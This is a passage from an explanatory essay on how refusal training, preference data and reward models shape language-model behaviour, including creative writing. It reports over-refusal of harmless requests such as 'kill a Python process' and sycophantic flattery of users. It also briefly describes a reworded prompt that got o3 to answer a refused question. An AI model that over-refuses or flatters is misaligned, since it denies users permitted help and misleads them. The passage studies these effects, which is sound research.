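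Preference data should rank a refusal above an answer when the request is harmful, and below it when the request is harmless. If a developer collects too few comparisons for harmless requests, training does little to stop the model from refusing everything.

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes a first training run at OpenAI on human-labelled data. The resulting model had a perfect safety score but refused every harmless request in the test set. The researchers traced the problem to the comparisons, which contained too few low-ranked refusals of harmless requests, even though they had told the labellers to collect varied answers.

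### Killing a person and killing a process

The questions "How do I kill a person?" and "How do I kill a Python process?" are worded alike, but the second is about stopping a computer program, so a model should answer it.

Suppose a refusal training set contains 40 prompts with the word "kill", all of them harmful. A model could learn to refuse requests that would help someone hurt a person, or to refuse any request containing "kill". Both rules fit the 40 examples perfectly, so the loss is the same. They differ only on requests outside those examples, such as a programmer asking how to kill a process.

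Now add 40 harmless prompts containing "kill", each with an ordinary answer. A model that used only the word could do no better than give refusal a probability of 0.5, which makes its average loss on the decision to refuse

−log 0.5 ≈ 0.69.

A model that also took the words "Python process" into account could bring that loss close to 0, so training would push it to use the rest of the sentence. The same would apply to "suicide", which appears in requests for methods but also in questions from students, relatives and novelists.

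To test for this problem, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote *XSTest*, a set of 250 harmless questions that resemble harmful ones and 200 harmful counterparts. They sorted the models' replies by hand. One category was partial refusal, in which a model both refuses and answers, as when it warns that killing time at the airport is unsafe and then suggests ways to pass the time.

| Model | Harmless questions fully refused | Harmless questions partially refused | Harmful questions fully refused |
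|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original system prompt | 38% | 21.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 2, no system prompt | 14% | 15.6% | 97.5% |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 0.8% | 0.8% | 23.5% |
| Mistral 7B, safety system prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% | 97.5% |

These refusals came from the system prompt as well as from training. Removing the original prompt cut Llama 2's full refusals by more than half without retraining. Meta dropped that prompt after criticism, which included an early version of these results.

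Llama 2 did worst on questions about violence in a safe setting, such as a sport or a video game. With its original system prompt, it fully refused 24 of the 25 questions and partly refused the other. Even without a system prompt, it refused to help someone beat their partner at checkers. Mistral with its safety prompt refused to advise a director on blowing up a fake hospital in a film, on the grounds that this was "not ethical or appropriate".

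Röttger and colleagues say the likely cause is lexical overfitting, meaning that the models had become too sensitive to particular words. The checkers refusal fits this explanation well, but the researchers couldn't confirm it because the training data for Llama 2 and Mistral wasn't public.

Some refusals of fiction may also be deliberate. Röttger and colleagues suggest that it might be worth refusing a question such as how to stage a massacre for a TV show, since people could otherwise get harmful instructions by claiming to be writing fiction. A developer who agreed would have a reason to train its model to respond more cautiously when a user mentions a novel, although this would make the model less useful to honest novelists.

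### How many refusals are too many?

Bianchi and colleagues controlled the training data, so they could test causes more directly than Röttger and colleagues could. They mixed between 100 and 2,000 of their safety examples into 20,000 ordinary instructions and fine-tuned a separate copy of LLaMA 7B, an early Meta model, on each mixture.

Without safety examples in its training data, the model gave unsafe replies to 44 of 50 malicious instructions in a manual review. Harmfulness began to fall with 100 examples, and 500 to 1,000 reduced it substantially. But with 2,000 examples, about 9% of the training mixture, the model gave overcautious replies to more than half of 50 harmless questions from an early version of XSTest.

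This is good evidence that refusal examples cause over-refusal, but it doesn't show that individual words are responsible. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that their data had too few harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, but they didn't test this by adding more. They also found that models trained to refuse questions such as "How do I break into a house?" followed harmful instructions more often than models trained to refuse instructions such as "Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house." The harm is the same in both, so the models had partly learned to respond to grammatical form.

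Mu and colleagues later varied the balance between requests the model should refuse and requests it should answer, which included harmless borderline cases. They found a clear trade-off between safety and over-refusal. Over-refusal therefore depends on the harmless examples as well as the number of refusals.

A 2024 experiment makes the surface-cue explanation less certain. *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* describes models trained only on answers, without the requests that prompted them. The researchers mixed 100, 200 or 500 refusals into about 1,000 ordinary answers. Each refusal explained which safety policy it followed. Afterwards, the models refused harmful requests nearly as often as models trained on requests and answers together.

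The fine-tuning data for these models never paired a harmful request with a refusal, so the models must have learned to recognise harmful requests mostly in pretraining. This fits the refusals by base models described in the previous section. The refusal examples only had to teach the models how to respond to the requests they recognised as harmful.

They also couldn't have learned from fine-tuning that prompts containing "kill" lead to refusals, because they saw no prompts. Yet the researchers found no substantial difference between how often these models and those trained on pairs wrongly refused harmless XSTest questions. If biased prompts were the main cause of over-refusal, the models that saw no prompts should have wrongly refused much less. Removing the skewed prompts therefore doesn't seem to be enough to prevent over-refusal, at least with a few hundred examples. Words may still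 matter, since a refusal that mentions killing could itself link the word to refusing.

### Hotline numbers and rule-based rewards

Human raters can add their own habits to refusal training. In one OpenAI experiment, some raters who ranked replies about self-harm favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which wouldn't have helped users in other countries. Mu and colleagues blame insufficiently detailed instructions, which leave raters to rely on their own judgement. They warn that this can make a model overcautious or judgmental.

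This experiment shows how deliberate training can produce an unintended pattern. OpenAI wanted a caring response to someone in danger, and the raters chose what looked caring to them. If raters judged sad stories the same way, they might favour the ones that offer comfort, but the experiment doesn't show whether they do.

Rule-based rewards give raters less to decide. Mu and colleagues broke the desired behaviour into simple statements about a reply, such as whether it contains a short apology, declines the request, or uses judgmental language. A language model estimates the probability that each statement is true. The total reward is

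R_total = R_helpful + Σ wᵢφᵢ,

where R_helpful is the score from an ordinary reward model trained on helpfulness, φᵢ is usually one of these estimated probabilities, and wᵢ is its weight. The researchers fitted the weights so that the total reward ranks ideal replies above flawed ones, and flawed ones above unacceptable ones.

The right reply depends on the request. For the question about killing a person, "I can't help with that" should score well, while "That request is reprehensible" should lose points for judging the user. For the question about the Python process, both replies should score badly because the model should just answer. When a user asks for methods of self-harm, the model should ideally decline with an empathetic apology that acknowledges how the person feels. OpenAI therefore designed these refusals to be gentle and treated moralising as a fault.

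The team compared three large models, using reviewers who didn't know which model had written each reply:

| Safety training | Replies without unsafe content | Harmless requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| None, only helpfulness data | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Human-labelled safety data | 100% | 84.7% |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The model trained on human-labelled data was the safest, but it refused about 15% of harmless requests, even after the researchers fixed the data that had made the first run refuse everything. Safety data made up only about 3% of SFT examples and 1% of preference comparisons. The model trained with rule-based rewards was slightly less safe but avoided most of the over-refusal. It answered 99.5% of the harmless XSTest questions that fell within OpenAI's content policy, so Llama 2's rates don't show what later training can do. The reviewers were members of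 the research team, so an independent test would be more convincing.

### Judging the answer instead of the request

Refusal training can also fail when a request is reworded. Yuan and colleagues gave o3, an OpenAI model trained to refuse harmful requests, two prompts asking for the electrical settings needed to ignite a firework compound from a distance. One was worded like a harmless-sounding technical specification, and o3 answered it in full. The other began "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance", and o3 refused.

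Their solution was the safe-completion method introduced earlier, which is based on whether the answer is safe rather than whether the request looks malicious. In the supervised stage, the developers show the model OpenAI's safety policy with a prompt and record its reasoning and answer. Another model filters out unsafe answers. The developers then train the model to produce the remaining reasoning and answers from the prompts alone, without the policy.

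In the reinforcement learning stage, a reply can earn its helpfulness score directly, by doing the task, or indirectly, by supporting the user's "underlying well-being and goals" with alternatives or a well-explained refusal. When asked for those settings, GPT-5 declined to give numbers but pointed to safety standards and offered to draft a checklist for equipment suppliers.

The researchers trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, one with refusal training and one with safe completions, and kept everything else as similar as they could. On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, the safe-completion version was safer when the user's intent was unclear and about as safe otherwise. On a four-point helpfulness scale, it scored more than one point higher for malicious requests but only slightly higher for harmless ones.

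Because of that pattern, safe completions reduce over-refusal less than the headline result suggests. The scale gives a bare refusal 1 point, and 2 points to a reply that doesn't help with the task but offers safety education or general advice on well-being. Some of the gain therefore comes from replacing short refusals with longer ones. However, in comparisons on illicit behaviour, human reviewers judged the safe-completion version more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained version 30% of the time, with similar safety ratings.

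GPT-5 also beat o3 on helpfulness in the same kind of comparison, 56% to 32%. But GPT-5 differed from o3 in many other ways, so the matched pair is better evidence for the training method.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of research that replaces bare refusals with explanations and safer alternatives. Its method makes refusals more constructive without changing which requests are refused. That could make a justified refusal more useful, but it wouldn't by itself fix over-refusal. If a model wrongly refused a programmer's question about a Python process, the programmer would get a more thoughtful reply but still have to look up the command elsewhere.

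### Does refusal training soften stories?

Refusal training explains declined requests and inserted warnings well, because refusals changed when researchers changed the training data. None of the experiments above measured whether a model's stories also became gentler or ended more neatly.

Bianchi and colleagues tested the general quality of their models' answers by comparing them with an older OpenAI model's answers to 300 ordinary instructions. The model trained with 2,000 safety examples won 33% of comparisons and the model trained with none won 30%, a difference within the margin of error, so the extra refusals didn't noticeably harm ordinary answers. But ChatGPT was the judge, and it would have had no particular reason to penalise a story in which all the characters reconcile.

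Refusal training could affect stories in several ways. PALMS showed that a small set of examples can change answers on subjects it doesn't cover. Some refusals also teach models to give moral advice, like the reply about insults that recommends kindness. And creative requests can end up among the harmful prompts. Bianchi and colleagues had GPT-3.5-turbo turn questions into instructions, and one of the examples they gave it changed "How do I kill people?" into a request for a poem about ways to kill people. If similar conversions reached the training set, the models learned to refuse some requests for dark poems.

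The Olmo 3 results only partly fit this explanation. A model that had learned to avoid death and suicide should have expressed less sadness in its writing, but the sadness in Olmo's writing didn't fall during post-training. The anger did, mostly during SFT, when developers often introduce refusals. Training a model to stay kind and respectful could plausibly reduce anger without reducing sadness, but so could the ordinary example answers used in SFT.

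OpenAI has some evidence that training on ordinary answers can make a model more cautious. Mu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on purely helpful data made a medium-sized model safer, even though the data contained no requests for unsafe content. They think the data may have taught the model politeness, which tends to correlate with safety. If learned politeness can change how a model responds to dangerous requests, it can probably also change how the model writes villains. A developer could then remove every refusal from the training data and still get mild villains.

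Safe completions add another possible cause because they reward partial and redirected answers. The story about the father's death would normally fall outside the safety policy, but a story about suicide might not. Suppose a bleak version scores 0.9 for helpfulness, but the safety model is slightly uneasy and gives it 0.8. A consoling version is less well written and scores 0.8 for helpfulness, but gets a full 1 for safety. The rewards are then

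0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and 0.8 × 1 = 0.80.

The consoling story scores higher, although both stories are harmless and the bleak one is better. These scores are invented, and a well-calibrated safety model would give both stories a 1. Even then, the consoling story might score higher on helpfulness if that score includes the user's well-being.

Bianchi and colleagues released their training data, so testing the simpler explanation would take fairly little work. A researcher could fine-tune a newer base model on the same series of mixtures, from no safety examples to 2,000, then ask each version for a thousand stories about the father who dies before the quarrel is settled. If the forgiving letter became more common as the refusals increased, refusal training would be a likely cause. The experiment would also need a model trained with 2,000 extra answers by GPT-3.5-turbo to harmless questions. If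 that model wrote as many forgiving letters as the one trained on 2,000 safety examples, the refusals wouldn't be the cause, and GPT-3.5-turbo's style would be a more likely explanation.

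## What preference data rewards

If refusal training doesn't explain why models' stories are gentler, preference data is one of the main alternative explanations. Even if only a slight majority of raters preferred consoling answers, training could make the model give them almost every time.

### From a slight preference to a strong habit

Preference training raises the average reward of a model's answers but penalises the model for moving too far from the version it started as. In symbols, it looks for the model π that maximises

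E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_old).

Here x is the prompt, y is an answer and r is its reward. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the new model's probabilities differ from the old model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The ideal result is

π_new(y | x) = π_old(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The new probability of an answer is therefore proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/β). DPO aims for the same result.

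To take an invented case, suppose raters compare a calm ending with a tense one and choose the calm one 56% of the time. Reward models usually assume that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(calm wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_calm − r_tense))).

A win rate of 56% implies a reward difference of ln(56/44), or about 0.24. If β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of a calm ending by exp(0.24/0.1), or about 11. A model that wrote tense endings half the time before training would write them about 8% of the time afterward.

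The raters in this example chose the tense ending in 44 of every 100 comparisons, so as a group they disliked it only slightly. How far the model moves depends heavily on β. The share of tense endings would be 38% at β = 0.5 and less than 1% at β = 0.05. It would match the raters' 44% only at β = 1. The result also depends on where the model starts. A model that began with 80% tense endings would still write them 26% of the time at β = 0.1.

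The calculation assumes that the reward matches the raters' choices exactly, that all calm endings receive one reward and all tense endings another, and that training reaches the ideal result, which real training only approximates. Endings also differ in quality, and a well-written tense ending could easily receive a higher reward than a dull calm one. Developers can also add other terms to the reward, as OpenAI did with its rule-based rewards. Still, a preference too weak for anyone to notice could change a model's habits, so differences of several percentage points in what raters choose are worth taking seriously.

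### Raters favour familiar text

Psychologists have long found that people tend to like things that are familiar and easy to process. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that raters therefore favour conventional answers, a tendency it calls typicality bias.

They tested this on HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and for overall helpfulness. From it they took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating. They then measured how probable each answer was according to two base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5, and fitted the equation

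r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_old(y | x) + noise,

where r_true is the answer's real usefulness. If α is above zero, raters reward an answer for being typical as well as for being useful. The estimates were 0.57 with Llama and 0.65 with GLM, both clearly above zero.

*Verbalized Sampling* then puts this reward into the formula for the ideal result, which gives

π_new(y | x) ∝ π_old(y | x)^γ exp(r_true(x, y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

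When several answers are equally useful, as several endings to a story might be, only the exponent γ changes how likely the model is to choose each one. It works like the low sampling temperature described earlier, except that training has made the effect permanent. If γ were 3 and the old model chose one of two endings 60% of the time, the trained model would choose it 77% of the time. The measured α can't go directly into this formula, because the researchers used an average probability per token and the formula needs the probability of the whole answer.

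Part of the bias that α appears to measure could also be a preference for clear writing. Two answers can be equally correct while one rambles or breaks off. A base model may well assign a lower probability to the worse answer, and raters would have good reason to rate it lower.

Typicality bias strengthens whatever is already most common, so it would favour consoling endings only in a model that already leaned toward them. Olmo 3's base model wrote more conflict than human authors did, so the bias is a poor explanation for most of the conflict the model later lost. It fits the later stages better, because the model was already fairly calm after SFT, and a bias toward its most typical stories could have made it calmer during DPO.

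The model can still give less typical answers. When Zhang and colleagues asked finished models for several answers at once, each with its probability, the creative writing was 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as when they asked for one answer. The method recovered about two thirds of the base model's variety. Someone who keeps getting the forgiving letter could ask for five endings with their probabilities, and one of them might well be unresolved.

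Collecting more comparisons wouldn't necessarily help. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that a reward model that learned the raters' preferences perfectly would also learn their typicality bias. The same paper found that some models were more varied than the text they were meant to match, so models don't always become too uniform.

### Different raters reward different things

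People who rate answers don't all want the same thing. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) compared seven preference datasets without deciding beforehand what to look for. They turned the two answers in each pair into vectors and subtracted one from the other. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that described each difference using a few features, typically about four, from a fixed list of 32. GPT-5 described each feature in words, based on examples. The researchers then estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of winning, after allowing for length.

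These are some of the larger effects, in percentage points:

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses cautious, noncommittal framing | −21 |
| LMArena | Leaves out sexual or intimate roleplay | −14 |
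| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| PRISM | Asserts a definite opinion | −8 |
| Community Alignment | Is optimistic and leaves out criticism | +12 |
| Reddit | Gives a definite, unqualified answer | +8 |

HH-RLHF is an early dataset that Anthropic collected to train helpful and harmless assistants, and its raters generally rewarded refusals of dangerous requests. LMArena is a public website where visitors compare two models' answers and vote. They voted against refusals more strongly than against almost anything else, and often chose a toxic answer over a refusal. Training on LMArena votes alone would probably produce a less avoidant model. The HH-RLHF raters' preference can't come from a general human dislike of dark material, since LMArena's visitors, at least, don't share it.

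Raters also disagree about criticism. Reddit users preferred answers that took a critical stance and stressed bad consequences, while Community Alignment raters preferred answers that did neither. Developers often mix several datasets, so a model may be trained on contradictory preferences, and its behaviour may depend on how much of each dataset was used.

The optimism result is at most indirect evidence that raters reward softened fiction, because it concerns a different kind of text. The prompts in Community Alignment include requests for outfits for a formal event and for help building a website. Someone who doesn't want a critique of the technology industry when planning a website may still want a bleak ending in a novel. The same raters also marked down, by 7 points, answers that dwelt on growth, resilience and community support, so they weren't simply rewarding comfort. None of the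 features that Movva and colleagues report distinguishes consoling story endings from open ones.

A dataset can record a preference only where the answers differ. In PRISM, 21 models supplied the answers, which varied a lot in tone and in willingness to engage. In Community Alignment, one model wrote all the answers and was instructed to express diverse values, so they varied more in subject and less in style.

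These effects are correlations, and raters may have been responding to something else that tends to accompany a feature. But the researchers showed that changing the labels changes what a reward model learns. They took 1,000 of the LMArena comparisons in which a visitor had most clearly preferred an unsafe answer to a refusal, and swapped the winner and loser. A reward model trained on the original votes chose the safe answer 8.9% of the time in a safety test, where guessing would give 25%. After the swap it chose the safe answer 46.2% of the time, and its other scores hardly changed. Nobody has tried this with story endings, but the same method would apply. A researcher could find pairs in which only one story ends in forgiveness, reverse the votes, and see whether the resulting model still writes the letter.

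### Nuance is welcome, hedging isn't

Raters like nuance but dislike uncertainty, and these findings are compatible given what the studies measured. *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment* (Kyrychenko, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) analysed 7,960 English conversations from PRISM. Participants wrote their own prompts and scored each reply on a scale up to 100. A Google classifier estimated the probability that each reply showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity or nuance.

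Reasoning and nuance predicted a high score better than anything else, especially on controversial topics. When the classifier's probability rose by 0.1, the odds that the reply would be the participant's favourite rose by about 11%. (The paper gives 18% because it divides the effect of going from 0 to 1 by ten, which overstates the effect of a small step.) The researchers treated reasoning and nuance as one quality because the two so often occurred together. By the classifier's definition, a reply is nuanced if it includes several points of view or adds useful detail and context, all of which it can do while sounding completely confident.

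Participants gave lower scores to replies that supported a claim with a personal experience. People may reasonably object when a chatbot claims an experience it can't have had, such as burying its father, so the low scores don't show that they dislike stories about private grief.

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, counted expressions of doubt, such as "I'm not sure, maybe", in the datasets used to train an older open reward model. These appeared in 5.02% of the rejected answers and 4.47% of the chosen ones. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged answers 9% less often than plain ones. They didn't favor emphatic certainty either, since expressions such as "I'm 100% certain" were also slightly more common among rejected answers.

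The reward model penalized doubt much more than the raters did. It gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Zhou and colleagues scored only the opening words of answers about capital cities, such as "I think it's", so the gap might be smaller for complete answers. They also found that base versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 expressed doubt more often than certainty, while versions trained on human feedback did the reverse.

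Zhou and colleagues ran these tests in 2023, but newer reward models have the same bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them, including the top model in a public ranking, by comparing answers that began "The answer is" with the same answers beginning "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". All five gave wrong answers higher scores when they were stated directly than when they were hedged. When the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%.

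A developer who wanted to could remove much of this bias. Fein and colleagues averaged the reward model's internal activity over hedged answers, subtracted the average for direct answers, and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction p that represents hedging. They then removed that direction from the activity h for every new answer:

h_new = h − (p · h) p.

This reduced the bias in all five reward models. Afterwards, the models tended to prefer direct answers when they could judge the question correctly and hedged answers when they got it wrong. So they had some information about their own reliability, which the general bias against hedging had hidden.

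Corrections can go too far, though. Reward models once favoured long answers, and developers selected their data to prevent this. Several newer reward models penalise length so strongly that they sometimes score a short wrong answer above a long correct one. OpenAI's effort to remove pointless caveats could also go too far.

Ambiguity in a question is somewhat different from uncertainty about a fact. A question about the cast of *Annie* is ambiguous if the user doesn't specify which film version they mean, even when the model can list the cast of every version. The most relevant evidence on ambiguity is how raters respond to clarifying questions, and it is weak. In HH-RLHF, answers that gave direct advice instead of asking clarifying questions had a 7-point advantage. But raters were neutral or mildly positive about most of the several other features in the dataset that involve asking the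 user something. One of these, combining specific suggestions with well-aimed questions, had a 6-point advantage, so raters may dislike vague questions more than useful ones.

The way developers collect comparisons could also lower the ratings of clarifying questions. According to Lambert, raters normally judge only the last reply in a conversation. A rater who compares "Which film do you mean?" with a reply that names an actress sees that the question delays the answer, but doesn't see the better answer that would have followed. If the actress was in the film the rater had in mind, her name would look like a perfect answer. This may help explain why the models in Su and Cardie's tests noticed ambiguous questions much more often than they asked about them. The effect would be unintended, because OpenAI's published guidance recommends asking.

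### Flattery and disagreement

One possible cause of sycophancy is preference data in which the same person writes the prompt and judges the answers. Someone who wrote a business plan, for example, is more likely to choose the kinder of two assessments of it. Lambert lists as an open question whether one person should do both jobs. Separating them is harder in longer conversations, because someone has to choose a reply before the prompt writer can write the next message.

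Reward models learn to favour flattery. Fein and colleagues found sycophancy in the current reward models they tested, and it was one of the biases their correction couldn't remove. Hedging seems to correspond roughly to one direction in a reward model's activity, while flattery is mixed up with other things. This is plausible, since a reward model can recognise a hedge from its first few words, but it has to determine whether the user is right to tell flattery from accurate agreement.

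This could partly explain why OpenAI's models still flattered users after twenty months of public commitments to candour. It can't establish what caused the overly agreeable GPT-4o update that the company withdrew in 2025, because the feedback behind a commercial model is usually private. Lambert reports that, as of 2026, nobody had released an open model together with all its human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

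Raters don't always prefer agreeable replies. In the PRISM conversations, compassion raised a reply's score only slightly, by about 2% for each 0.1 increase. Toxic replies got lower scores on average but were somewhat more likely to be a participant's favourite, mostly in conversations about controversial topics. Kyrychenko and colleagues suggest that developers lose important detail when they reduce scores to a single winner. People who wrote toxic prompts gave toxic replies higher scores than other people did, so a model trained to suit each user separately might become more hostile with some of them.

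On politics, the PRISM raters marked down replies that asserted a definite opinion, and gave even lower ratings to replies that wouldn't engage. They liked neutral discussions of religion and substantive answers about abortion. A model trained on their choices would probably answer the question about which tax plan is better with a balanced list of considerations, which is also what OpenAI asks for in its rules. Since the rules and the raters' preferences both lead to this answer, we can't tell from the answer which one produced it.

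### The lighthouse stories

The lighthouse study is the closest researchers have come to tracing one habit in fiction back through the training data. Hamilton and Mimno gave each of four models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a 7B reasoning version of Olmo 3) five versions of the request "Write a story", 1,000 times per version. This produced 20,000 stories totalling 12.8 million words. A smaller model picked out the names, places and professions in each story, and a statistical test found where frequency dropped sharply in the ranking of these words. The 11 words above that point turned up in 88.3% of the stories.

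Just over half the stories had a lighthouse, and nearly half had a keeper. "Elias" appeared in 26.5%, "Mara" in 16.7% and "Elara" in 13.1%. Claude titled 56% of its stories "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret". Other common professions included clockmaker, baker, fisherman and librarian, which suggest a quiet, preindustrial world. That setting seems to leave little room for serious conflict, but Hamilton and Mimno counted words and didn't measure tension or how the stories ended.

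They then looked for the words in text the models might have learned from. In 2,700 contemporary novels, "Elias" was about 900 times rarer than in the generated stories. Amateur stories from Reddit had similarly low rates, and so did Olmo 3's pretraining text, even after a classifier had selected the fiction. The words were most concentrated in the post-training data, where the share of stories containing any of them rose by stage:

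| Stage | Stories | Share with at least one of the 11 words |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 68,674 | 3.0% |
| DPO | 6,876 | 8.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3,408 | 10.9% |

About three quarters of these stories came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and only 2.6% of those contained one of the words. The rates were higher in some small datasets. In one used to train models to follow several instructions at once, 20.4% of 1,650 stories contained at least one of the words.

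Even 10.9% is far below 88.3%, and Hamilton and Mimno conclude that frequency can't explain the result. Under the formula for preference training, a word can be rare in the data and still become dominant if the stories containing it are usually preferred. Suppose a model used these words in 3% of its stories after SFT, matching its training data, and β was 0.1. That share would rise to 88% if stories with the words were preferred to stories without them only about 63% of the time.

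Hamilton and Mimno counted these words only in the accepted story of each DPO comparison, so we don't know whether stories containing them usually won. DPO learns from the difference between the accepted and rejected stories. If 8% of the rejected stories also contained these words, the comparisons would do little to make the model use them more, but the effect could be strong if the rejected stories hardly ever contained them. The rejected stories are in the same public data, so someone could settle this by counting the words there too.

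Hamilton and Mimno's suggestion that training steered the models toward the safest stories is speculation. It could explain why the models moved away from the fan fiction and adult material, but not why they chose a lighthouse over a farm or a train station. Typicality bias might explain that choice. Many harmless stories are about equally good, and if the lighthouse already had a slight lead among them, the bias could have made it dominant.

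Models from four organisations wrote nearly the same story, which is also hard to explain by one company's choices. Hamilton and Mimno think current models probably share some preference data. The models might also have learned from one another's output, since supervised fine-tuning examples often come from other models. Either way, a company's model could pick up a habit that the company never chose and never saw in its own raters' votes.

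### What reward models inherit from pretraining

Developers usually make a reward model by training a language model to give scores, and some of the language model's habits from pretraining survive. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. Each model scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

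Reward models built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", while those built on Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". One developer trained a Llama version and a Gemma version on the same comparisons, but the top answer was still "Freedom" for the Llama version and "Love" for the Gemma version. Among their ten highest-scoring words, the Gemma models averaged five about relationships and none about achievement, while the Llama models averaged 3.67 about relationships and 2.33 about achievement.

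The researchers found the same difference in the probabilities that the base models gave these words before any preference training. To check that preference data wasn't responsible, they trained their own reward models from small Llama and Gemma models with identical comparisons and settings. The gap between the two narrowed early in training and then stopped narrowing, but it mostly closed when they used about 100,000 comparisons. A reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both after that many. Another group's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed after more than 630,000 comparisons, though that group had used a method designed to preserve more of the original model.

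In the formula for preference training, pretraining can therefore affect both π_old, the model's starting probabilities, and the reward r, which is supposed to represent what people want. This complicates the comparison between base and finished models, because a habit that first becomes common during preference training may come partly from the reward model's own pretraining, not just from the raters. If a developer builds its reward model on another company's base model, the habit may come partly from that company's pretraining.

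A reward model that favours the words "love", "harmony" and "compassion" might also favour a story in which the daughter forgives her father. That is a guess, since most of the evidence concerns one-word answers. Christian and colleagues cite earlier work that found similar patterns in answers of several words, but nobody has tested whole stories. A researcher could do this fairly easily by taking the Llama and Gemma reward models trained on identical comparisons and having both score the same pairs of endings, one in which the daughter forgives her father and one in which she doesn't. If the Gemma version favoured forgiveness by a wider margin, the raters couldn't be the reason, because both versions were trained on the same comparisons.

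The same applies when developers replace human raters with language models, as many now do to save money. These models have had their own pretraining and post-training, and some overrate stories with little tension. Lambert says the balance between human and AI feedback in the latest models is unknown. A company could therefore train a model to favor calm endings even if no person had asked for them, and the preference would not appear in its records of human votes.

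## Tests of released models

Outsiders can't inspect the training data or reward model behind a commercial assistant, but they can send it prompts and study the answers. Such tests can show that a pattern of avoidance exists, how strong it is, and for which models and topics it is strongest. They rarely establish the cause, because a released model's answers depend on every stage of its training, plus any filters and system prompt its developer has added.

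*Style over Story* (Jung, Choi and colleagues, 2025) points out that the same feature of a model's fiction can have different causes. If a model writes a dull villain, it may lack the skill to write a better one, its training text may have been full of dull villains, or it may have learned to prefer them. Researchers can sometimes narrow down the cause by changing one feature of a request and keeping the rest fixed.

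### Playing villains

The villain experiment that Rigby and colleagues discuss comes from *Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers took a large collection of scenes, many from well-known novels, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro sort the characters into four moral levels. The levels are paragons (such as Jean Valjean), flawed but good characters, egoists (who put their own interests first without necessarily wishing anyone harm), and villains (such as Joffrey Baratheon).

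The test used 800 characters, 200 from each level. Each model received a character profile and a scene, with instructions to perform the part as an expert actor. Language models then looked for moments that didn't fit the profile and rated each from 1 (minor) to 5 (severe). The score for a performance was

S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1Dₘ + 0.15T,

where D is the sum of those ratings, Dₘ is the worst single rating, and T is the number of turns the character speaks. These are the averages across all the models:

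| Moral level | Share of characters in the full collection | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Paragons | 23.6% | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good | 46.3% | 3.14 |
| Egoists | 27.5% | 2.71 |
| Villains | 2.6% | 2.62 |

The score falls at every level, but nearly three quarters of the fall comes between the flawed characters and the egoists.

There is some reason to doubt the scoring. Four extra turns of dialogue add 0.6 points, slightly more than the whole gap between paragons and villains. A bonus for length makes sense because a longer performance has more room for mistakes, but the comparison depends on the bonus being the right size. The raters' judgements can also be odd. In one scene, a rater deducted four points because a paranoid king admitted to being bored.

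In that scene, Maeve, a scheming fairy queen, wants to get into the tower of Erawan, a suspicious king. GLM-4.6, which played villains best of the models tested, had them probe each other with calculated smiles. Claude Opus 4.1 had them insult each other, and Erawan shoved Maeve. Claude failed to write a good villain, but it hardly avoided conflict, since its version was more openly hostile than the scene called for.

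So a model that rarely writes anger unprompted, such as the finished Olmo 3, may still write plenty of it when the prompt describes a cruel king. Some violent characters were among the easiest to play, including Francis Begbie from *Trainspotting*. Yi and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is playing manipulative and deceitful characters. Their list of extreme cases supports this only weakly, because "manipulative" is among the traits of four of the five hardest villains but also three of the five easiest.

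### Does safety training explain the weak villains?

Yi and colleagues think safety training suppresses selfish and deceitful behaviour even in fiction. They tested only finished models, so their evidence is indirect. The most direct test would compare the same model with and without safety training.

The ranking of models is part of the evidence. The Claude models, which the paper describes as renowned for strong safety training, did very well on a general chat leaderboard but ranked between 10th and 16th of 18 at playing villains. However, Qwen3-Max (2.33) and DeepSeek-V3 (2.41) had the two lowest scores, while a later DeepSeek model came second (2.82). A reputation for safety is also a poor measure of how much safety training a model received.

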